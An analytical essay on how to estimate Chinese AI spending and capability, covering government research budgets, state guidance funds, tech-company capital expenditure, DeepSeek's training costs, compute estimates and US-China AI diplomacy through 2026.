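The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold asked readers to take only an order of magnitude from it, and warned that the component figures "should not be cited on their own". They had low to moderate confidence that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They were more confident in ruling out tens of billions, because all the research and development that the ministry identified came to about $63 billion. Even $20 billion for AI would have taken nearly a third of that, while the government was also paying for work on spacecraft, aircraft, vaccines and much else.

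The finance ministry's accounts might be false, but they can be partly checked for 2017, when the ministry reported 396 billion yuan of public research and development spending and the National Bureau of Statistics reported 349 billion. Two agencies of the same government could share an error, but a gap of about 13 per cent suggests that they had not agreed on a number. Acharya and Arnold also point out that Beijing was pressing for more research spending, which would encourage officials to overstate it. Neither total would include money for a secret programme outside the published accounts, and CSET's method could not have found it.

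### Why IDA found only $138 million

Two months later, Colvin and colleagues at IDA published a figure of $138 million for the same year. This is a small fraction of CSET's figure, but the two studies measured different things. IDA sought to count only Chinese spending that could fairly be compared with the US government's count of its non-military AI research. It included an item only if the money came from the central government, was mainly for AI, was for research and development, and the government was likely to provide it. To judge that last condition, Colvin and colleagues labelled each sum as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational.

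Colvin and colleagues also used the American government's definition of AI, which assigns each project to a single category. Robotics, large-scale data analysis and networked devices such as smart-city sensors have their own categories, so a project that trains a robot with machine learning counts as robotics. A search of the key programmes for words related to AI found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions, Colvin and colleagues classed only 11 as AI. Those 11 were worth 162 million yuan, or 0.7 per cent of the spending the study covered, compared with CSET's figure of 3 to 13 per cent.

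The $138 million has three parts:

- $32 million in grants from the natural science foundation, the only part that IDA considered fully comparable with American spending;
- $24 million from the key programmes, where local governments may have paid some of the cost;
- $82 million from a national "megaproject" on AI.

The megaproject accounts for well over half the total and is the least certain part. The government announced a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks without saying how it would divide the money. Colvin and colleagues judged that ten of the tasks were about AI and assumed every task would receive the same amount. The budget also appeared to cover several years.

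IDA compared the two studies programme by programme. In the programmes that both examined, IDA counted $138 million and CSET between $211 million and $452 million. Differences in how the teams defined AI and which projects they covered therefore explain a factor of between one and a half and three. The rest of the gap arose because CSET extended its percentages to China's whole public research budget, which IDA refused to do. The programmes IDA examined accounted for only about a tenth of that budget, and they were among the most transparent, since researchers compete for the money in public. IDA thought that nobody could analyse the other 90 per cent in the same detail, and concluded that a credible national total was impossible.

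IDA's percentages can still show how much depends on the definition. Put into CSET's formula, they give

64.9 × 1% + 371.8 × 0.7% ≈ 3.3 billion yuan,

or a little under $0.5 billion. IDA would rightly reject this as an estimate. But the same official accounts yield anything from $0.5 billion to $5.7 billion of civilian AI research, depending mainly on whether a smart factory counts as AI.

For the same reason, IDA's $138 million does not show that China was far behind the United States, whose government requested $654 million for its main category of non-military AI research in the 2020 fiscal year. IDA's figure is a lower bound drawn from a few programmes, while the American figure covers the civilian federal government. The two studies do agree that the evidence did not support claims that Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

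That finding is about 2018, before large language models became a commercial product and a national priority. The finance ministry reported about 1.15 trillion yuan of science and technology spending for 2024, 38 per cent more than in 2018, and AI's share has very probably grown too. If research and development still make up the same share of the total, $20 billion for AI would now be about a quarter of research and development spending, which is still very large but less implausible than it was. Neither study included what companies spend from their own funds, which matters more to frontier models than government grants do. The two studies are now useful mainly as lessons in method, and cannot be used to refute a claim about Chinese spending in 2026.

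### Why the errors run in different directions

The people who produced these numbers had different reasons to distort them. The central government wants to look restrained on defence, and its published defence budget understates what it spends. Local officials want credit for growth, and Chen and colleagues found evidence that they overstated it. A Chinese city that announces an enormous AI fund may attract companies and please Beijing even if the money never arrives. In Washington, an official who wants more money for American AI has little reason to question a report that China is spending far more. These incentives don't prove that anyone lied, but they help explain why the $70 billion figure was repeated so widely on so little evidence.

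Durns's argument depends on official figures having turned out to be false. There were hardly any official figures on AI to test, because the Chinese government had not declared a total. The most inflated number came from an American general, and American readers then mistook it for government research spending. They also misread the cities' targets as annual budgets. The cities share the blame because they announced sums they had not raised. But these errors are poor evidence that Beijing would falsify a declaration required by an agreement, and they count against the idea that Chinese AI is always bigger than it looks.

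The gaps in China's AI spending figures have several possible causes. The article on CSET's website calls them "certainly deliberate obfuscation". The study it summarises, by Colvin and colleagues, describes the data as scattered and incomplete but does not say this is deliberate. Some of the secrecy surely is, since China does not publish its budget for military research. But withholding a figure is different from publishing a false one, and Acharya and Arnold note that AI research is hard to identify even in American budget documents. The US government estimated that $319 million of AI research in 2020, about a third of the civilian total, fell under categories other than AI.

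The same problem would affect an agreement that limited spending on AI. A Chinese ministry or an American agency could stay under the limit by moving a project from AI to robotics, without publishing a false figure.

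## State funds, company spending, training costs and capability

Government research budgets pay for only a small part of Chinese AI. Much more money comes from state-backed investment funds and from technology companies' spending on chips and data centres. The published sums are very large, but some are money already paid out and others are amounts hoped for in the 2030s.

### From a fund's target to an AI company

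A guidance fund begins when a ministry, province or city announces a target size and puts in some public money, mostly from taxes and land sales. It then asks other investors for what Chinese officials call "social capital". Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, note that these investors are often state-owned companies or state-run banks, although the term suggests private money. The fund buys stakes in companies, either directly or through other funds.

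Money can fall short at every stage. In an appendix to their study of research spending, Acharya and Arnold followed it down for 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technologies in 2018:

- announced targets: $628 billion
- raised: at most a third of that, or $209 billion
- invested during the year: about $40 billion
- invested in AI: between $2 billion and $8 billion

Even the upper end of the last range is only slightly more than 1 per cent of the first figure. Acharya and Arnold made generous assumptions. They based the rate of investment on the national semiconductor fund, which was spending a fifth of its capital each year, although most funds spread theirs over as long as ten years. They also assumed that these funds were about twice as focused on AI as the government's research programmes. They suspected that the real sum was lower, and only a fraction of it would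 have paid for research.

Fundraising looked better a few years later but was still far below target. According to CSET, officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds by 2022 and had raised 6.51 trillion yuan toward a combined target of 12.84 trillion.

Adding up the funds' sizes can also count the same money twice. If a provincial fund puts a billion yuan into a city's fund, the billion appears in the capital of both. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 per cent of government funds' investment, by value, went through intermediate funds.

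IDA's *A Tentative Framework for Examining US and Chinese Expenditures* said in 2019 that nobody could tell how much of the planned money the Chinese government was spending, who supplied it or who received it. Beraja and colleagues have since filled part of that gap. They combined two investment databases with China's company register to cover 1,863 government funds, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. They traced the money through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90 per cent of it to companies that make or sell something. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies.

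Their definition of an AI company is very broad. They searched the business descriptions in 80 million registration records for terms such as "machine learning", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and about 1.4 million companies matched. A maker of automated packaging lines could qualify, and all the money it received would count as AI investment. This broad definition may explain much of the difference from CSET's estimate. If most of the $184 billion arrived after 2015, when the funds' AI investment began to grow steadily, the average would be around $20 billion a year, well above Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for 2018.

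Fewer than ten thousand AI-related firms received money from the government venture capital funds, about $19 million each on average. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, states that 23 per cent of the funds' investment went to 1.4 million such firms, but that is the number of companies that matched the keywords.

Acharya and Arnold had expected the state funds to invest badly, because their managers gain little from a risky success and so prefer established companies and industrial parks. Later evidence is more favourable. At the time of investment, companies backed by private investors had produced about three times as much software as state-backed ones. The state-backed companies' output then grew faster, by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023, though they still produced less in total. State funds were also spread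 more widely across poorer provinces than private funds, which suits regional development better than a race to build frontier models.

Beijing has since announced bigger national funds. A national AI industry fund registered in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). In March 2025 the economic planning agency announced a venture capital guidance fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, and officials launched it that December with three regional funds. It is planned to run for twenty years and also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen. If it raised the full amount and invested evenly, it would spend about 50 billion yuan a year across all its fields. Cities have added their own funds, including a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics in Shenzhen, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025).

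These averages can understate how much state money matters, because officials may concentrate it on a few companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI. But a fund's announced size is a poor guide to what any developer will receive.

### What the companies spend

The big technology companies now spend far more than the guidance funds. Most of their spending is capital expenditure, meaning money for long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded, publish results every quarter and could face penalties for false ones, so their figures are more dependable than those in a city's press release. ByteDance is private, and most of what outsiders know about its spending comes from unnamed sources.

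The table converts yuan at 6.67 to the dollar, the rate in Reuters' November 2026 reports.

| Company | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) | Spent |
| Alibaba | April to September 2026 | 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) | Spent |
| Alibaba | Three years, announced in 2025 | Over 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) | Announced, partly spent |
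| ByteDance | 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Under consideration |
| China Mobile, AI computing only | 2027 | Over 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) | Planned |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | Up to $725 billion | Planned |

Tencent's capital expenditure jumped to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, since the total also covers land, offices and intellectual property, according to *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网.

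In the same quarter, Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but it would have been plus 16.9 billion without large advance payments for computing power, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Some of that money may be recorded as capital expenditure when the equipment arrives, so adding the two figures could count it twice, but leaving out the advance payments understates how much cash Tencent committed. The company expects payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

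Alibaba has largely followed through on its announced spending. In two quarters it spent nearly a third of what it had promised for three years. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* also describes a plan, unveiled in September 2026, for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that in November the company's chief executive told investors that changing rules on computing power around the world might lead it to lower its long-term targets. An estimate of China's total capacity that includes the full 20 gigawatts may therefore be too high.

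Higher spending doesn't always buy more computing, either. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to dearer chip components.

ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending plan by at least 25 per cent in May, with a larger share for Chinese chips, according to Feng (2026) in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg report with its headline in Singapore dollars, later said that the company was considering spending as much as US$70 billion, more than double its 2025 total. ByteDance has also held preliminary talks about 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Ekonomim's *TikTok'un sahibi ByteDance'tan Çin'de dev yatırım* puts their cost at a still larger 800 to 960 billion yuan, an estimate that multiplies the planned gigawatts by 160 billion yuan each and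 is not a budget or contract figure.

The state telecom companies are shifting their spending from phone networks to AI. The American bank Citi estimates that AI infrastructure will take about 37 per cent of their capital expenditure in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027 (东方财富网, 2026, *花旗：维持三大中资电讯股"买入"评级 明年算力基建建设料重回焦点*). China Mobile, the largest, plans to buy more than 500 billion yuan of goods and services in 2027, but only about a fifth of that is for AI computing (Li, 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*).

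### Chinese and American totals on one definition

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, puts combined capital expenditure by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at about $35 billion for 2024, more than $50 billion for 2025 and about $100 billion for 2026, as the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) reports. The four American companies in the table plan to spend about seven times as much in 2026. Neither total is purely for AI, but both measure capital expenditure by large technology companies.

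The $100 billion estimate may already be too low. Tencent's spending over nine months and Alibaba's over two quarters total about $43 billion. That excludes Baidu, Alibaba's first quarter and all spending in the last three months of the year. ByteDance would have to spend less than $57 billion for the estimate to hold. If it does spend $70 billion, the American spending lead is closer to six to one, or even five to one. ByteDance also rents almost all of its data centres, and the rent may not appear in its capital expenditure.

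The difference reflects the companies' size more than their effort. Tencent and Google both put roughly 40 per cent of their third-quarter revenue into capital expenditure, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026).

Private investment looks even more lopsided. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion for American AI companies and $12.4 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. That measure mostly records purchases of shares by outside investors, so it misses ByteDance's spending from its own profits, DeepSeek's money from its founder's hedge fund and some state money. Adding it to capital expenditure would also count some money twice, because American developers raise money from investors and then pay much of it to the cloud companies that build the data centres.

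### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on a language model called V3. The main stage of training had taken 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 weakened to satisfy American export rules. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours more, and a final stage of adjustment took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour:

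2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek owned its cluster but estimated what it would have paid to rent it. The run used 2,048 chips, which would cost more than $60 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each.

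Few people outside the field noticed the V3 figure until DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. Many reporters then presented it as the cost of R1, or of all the company's technology, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. They were comparing the rental cost of one training run with the total spending of companies that also build many models and run them for users. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

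SemiAnalysis estimated a few days later that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and would spend $944 million running them. The server estimate is nearly 300 times the V3 cost, but the two are consistent because the estimate covers several years of equipment and the V3 cost covers less than two months' use of part of it. SemiAnalysis relied partly on industry contacts and didn't publish enough for others to reproduce the estimate.

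Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every active parameter and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, which anyone can confirm because DeepSeek published the model, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

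Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Running at a third or less of the maximum is ordinary; Meta reported about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024. The claim therefore does not require impossible efficiency, although DeepSeek could still have misstated the number of tokens.

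A fairer comparison with American practice is therefore between one final training run and another. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. V3 used about an eleventh as many and matched or beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He argued that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that it was cheaper by about as much as the normal yearly fall in costs would predict. Amodei runs a competitor to DeepSeek, but he is at least comparing similar things.

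In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. Its supplementary material put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, based on about 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 an hour. Some news reports gave this as the whole cost of R1, but it excludes the cost of training V3. The official figures for the two runs total about $5.87 million, excluding research. The researchers also disclosed that they had used older A100 chips for preparatory work with a smaller model. The reviewers could question the method, but they had no access to DeepSeek's accounts.

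DeepSeek's figure covered a narrow set of costs and was clearly labelled, and no public evidence shows that it was false. Most of the error came from readers, as with the $70 billion rumour, though this time they concluded that Chinese AI was far cheaper than it was. Neither official figure includes the value of anything DeepSeek may have gained from the answers of other companies' models.

### Counting chips and electricity

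Figures for chips and electricity are harder to fabricate than budget figures. McGuire says that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He gives no method in that article, but analysts usually estimate how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make with the foreign machines they have bought, multiply by the performance of each chip, and compare the result with what Nvidia and its American competitors sell.

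The first step is uncertain even for experts with access to intelligence. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Physical inspection reduces some of this uncertainty. The Canadian company TechInsights took apart Huawei's AI processors and found components made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Intermediaries had apparently ordered these components, which an estimate based only on Chinese factories would have missed.

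Domestically made chips are also only part of what Chinese developers use. They have imported others, legally and illegally, and rent more in data centres abroad. In November 2026 Washington announced new limits on that remote access, and shares in Chinese cloud companies fell, according to The Business Times. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that new export rules would affect the company's products and services in 2027. Investors and executives evidently think foreign computing matters, but their reactions don't show how much of it Chinese developers use.

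The number of chips can mislead as well. The American bank Goldman Sachs expected Chinese-made chips to account for more than half of AI chip shipments in China in 2026. But it estimated that they deliver only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing per unit of electricity as imported chips, and cost two to four times as much for the same computing. If a company splits its chip budget equally between the two kinds, it gets

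0.5 + 0.5 × (¼ to ½) ≈ 63 to 75 per cent

of the computing that the same money would have bought in imported chips. For Chinese companies, a dollar therefore buys less than the comparison of capital expenditure implies.

Electricity gives another estimate. SemiAnalysis tracked more than a thousand sites in mainland China, one by one, and counted over 24 gigawatts of completed data-centre capacity. It expects the United States to have about 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If both countries used equally good chips and devoted the same share of their capacity to AI, China would have

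24 / 56 ≈ 43 per cent

of American computing power. If every Chinese site relied on domestic chips, Goldman's efficiency range would cut that to between 4 and 13 per cent. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, and well below the top, because even the imported chips are often weaker than those American companies can buy. Goldman also found that customers were filling new Chinese data centres more slowly than expected because they couldn't get enough chips. A half-empty building counts fully towards the 24 gigawatts and does half the work.

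These shares are compatible with McGuire's 2 per cent, because his figure covers one year's production, while the shares cover everything installed, including imports. SemiAnalysis also counted about 20 gigawatts of Chinese capacity under construction or in planning, and 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Adding those to the total would repeat the mistake people make with guidance funds.

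Official targets are even weaker evidence. The Chinese government aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The target means little unless we know the precision of the calculations, because many chips perform about twice as many a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

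### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Capability is the measure that depends least on what a developer or a government declares, because anyone with access to a model can test it. But published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from about three months to more than a year.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | 8 months, no method given |
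| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models and the frontier | About 3 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months, from outside data |

Epoch AI is a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, and the UK institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Open models are those that their developers let anyone download. Many of the best are Chinese, but Meta made some of the leading open models of earlier years, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The lag of open models can therefore differ from China's lag, though people often treat them as the same.

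Comparisons of capability also depend on the choice of tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government office, found that the best American models beat DeepSeek's on almost every test it ran, with the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. Developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests, so scores on those tests may overstate a model's ability. The American office has an interest in results that favour American companies, although it published its methods and scores.

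Most measurements of the lead also compare public release dates. If an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, these measurements understate its lead by three months. A Chinese developer could hold a model back too, but China's leading companies have usually released theirs quickly to win users.

Turning a difference in scores into months adds a further complication. If the best American score rises by *r* points a year and the best Chinese model is *g* points behind, the lag is

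12 × *g* / *r* months.

If a Chinese model is 8 points behind and the frontier rises by 12 points a year, the lag is eight months. If the frontier rises by 24 points a year, the same gap is a lag of four months. An average lag can also mislead if it includes only American models that Chinese ones have already matched, because it leaves out the models that are hardest to match.

McGuire's figure of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, so it is a reasonable rough estimate for early 2026. But a model can be three months behind at answering exam questions and a year behind at long programming tasks, so an agreement about dangerous capabilities would have to consider each capability separately.

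### From money to capability

American companies outspend Chinese ones by perhaps six or seven to one, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. A simple calculation shows why these facts fit together. Suppose the leading developers use four times as much compute for training each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. Epoch AI's estimates for recent years are close to both numbers. Effective compute at the frontier then grows twelvefold a year. A follower who uses the same methods with a fraction *f* of the leader's compute will trail by

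log(1/*f*) / log(12) years.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| One-seventh | 9 months |
| One-twentieth | 14 months |
| One-fiftieth | 19 months |

Cutting the follower's compute from a seventh to a fiftieth of the leader's adds only ten months to its lag. The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that new methods reach the follower immediately. Neither assumption is quite true. Chinese developers may do better than would be expected from their spending because they copy, or because they find savings of their own, as DeepSeek did.

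The formula also helps explain McGuire's forecast. A lag of eight months corresponds to China having about a fifth as much compute as America. Stricter export controls would have to cut that to about one-fortieth to widen the lag to eighteen months, and to less than one-hundredth to widen it to twenty-four. McGuire's figure of 2 per cent for domestic production implies a lag of nineteen months, within the range he predicts, but China's compute would fall that low only if its developers lost nearly all their access to foreign chips, including those they already have.

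National spending is a better guide to how many people a country's companies can serve than to the quality of their best model. Alibaba's model research and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. 饶 reports that the company blamed both the cost of answering users' requests and investment in its models. The same chips can answer requests and train models, so a company could move capacity from customers to training without buying anything new.

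For the same reason, knowing exactly how much China spends on AI would do little to help establish whether one developer had exceeded a limit on training. V3's official run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Frontier runs are now far larger, but even one that drew 100 megawatts would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 24 gigawatts SemiAnalysis counted.

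## China's conduct in AI talks and in regulating its own developers

Spending figures are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want from an AI agreement. Their officials' conduct in talks since May 2024 is more direct evidence, though there have been few meetings and most were private. China has also taken public positions on AI at the United Nations and written rules for its own developers.

### Geneva and Lima

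The first official round of US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation, which included officials from technical ministries and the internet regulator. The choice of Yang suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

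Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper doesn't identify the four, and the former officials it names are American, so this may be only the American side's recollection. But both governments' public statements afterwards broadly matched this account. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance.

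Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match human abilities in general, and so saw losing control of it as a remote danger. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in such AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claims. He thinks Chinese developers have fallen behind because they lack computing power.

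China accepted more in Lima that November, when Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It did so after months of American pressure to discuss nuclear arms, and despite having suspended the existing talks in July because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", Asia Financial reported.

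Neither government defined "control" or explained where the decision begins. The sentence the two leaders agreed on would allow an AI system to scan radar data for incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. The accord is much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

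### Three summits in 2026

The dialogue then lapsed, and Sullivan's account suggests that Washington was largely responsible. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue it, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Their attitude changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic judged a new model, Mythos, too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at hacking. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in both capitals were alarmed, and this led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's May visit to Beijing.

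After Trump's visit to China, Xinhua reported an agreement on a new dialogue. But a news agency's summary of the White House fact sheet, published by Hindustan Times as *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, lists trade boards, aircraft orders and farm purchases and doesn't mention AI. Xiao (2026) wrote in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

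After the September summit, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call AI. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Americans may have mistaken politeness for agreement. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about any other agreement known only from an American account of what Xi said.

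Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but again asked for the United Nations to have the central role. The texts don't specify a starting date for the incident channel or whether it covers military systems.

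The channel will also be useless if China doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China refused. According to CBS News, the Chinese government announced in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Signing it would be a small step, but taking a call during the next crisis would be better evidence that China will use the channel.

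#### What Bessent and Beijing said about Shenzhen

The Straits Times quoted Bessent giving two versions of what Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would require a person's involvement each time an AI-guided drone chose a target. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

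In the Xinhua account that Global Times printed, Xi made a general call for human control of AI, which could cover either version but confirms neither. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a formal session of the new dialogue, although Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

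| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised AI safety and Chinese misuse | Objected to American restrictions | Everything, since there was no joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | "Control"; AI in warning and planning |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No AI item in the summary of the fact sheet | A new dialogue between governments | The agenda |
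| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same | "Incident"; what to share and how soon |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | AI under human control, with no mention of the military | "Major"; "involved" |

China behaved differently in Shenzhen from how the Americans remember it behaving in Geneva. A new American rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met. China's ministries objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. In the declaration with Trump and Putin, he also agreed to a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where officials could work out what the Lima sentence means.

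There are signs that China will deliver on its promises slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Chinese have learned not to fulfil a promise all at once and will "do it step by step". The article reports that China was on course to meet its 2026 soybean pledge but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Delivering gradually leaves Beijing something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. An AI agreement that both sides carried out in matching stages would suit this approach better than one that relied on a single large concession.

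### Military AI at the United Nations and beyond

China has taken its most detailed position on military AI in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A 2018 Chinese paper proposed that the talks should cover only weapons with five features:

- They are lethal.
- They act without human intervention throughout their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions or targets.
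- They learn by themselves, in ways that go beyond what people expect.

That April the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under the five-part definition, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army wants. It would not cover a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself but has an off switch, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. Five years later China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech as encouraging, but the five-part definition makes it less so. In November 2023 China abstained when 164 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons.

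China's record at the international summits on military AI is mixed. It endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023, but in Seoul in September 2024 it declined to endorse a more detailed blueprint that about sixty countries, including the United States, supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration.

A suspicious reader would say that Beijing wants credit for opposing autonomous weapons while its army builds them, though other military powers also protect their options. The United States opposes a treaty ban on such weapons, and Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China's definition is public, so it isn't evidence of a secret plan, but it does show how Chinese officials might interpret a vague promise. If they regard any weapon with an off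 switch as under human control, they could believe they were keeping the Shenzhen understanding while using far less human involvement than Americans expected.

### Civilian rules and a new organisation in Shanghai

China has taken part more readily in civilian AI diplomacy. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023 and co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution in 2024. It did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul AI summit that May, though the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration while the United States and Britain refused.

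In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. Xiao reports that some in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on chips and other AI supplies. The organization could serve Chinese interests, since a headquarters in Shanghai would help China set the agenda. China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance also condemned "technological monopolies", plainly meaning American export controls, and developing countries that want affordable AI may find that message appealing.

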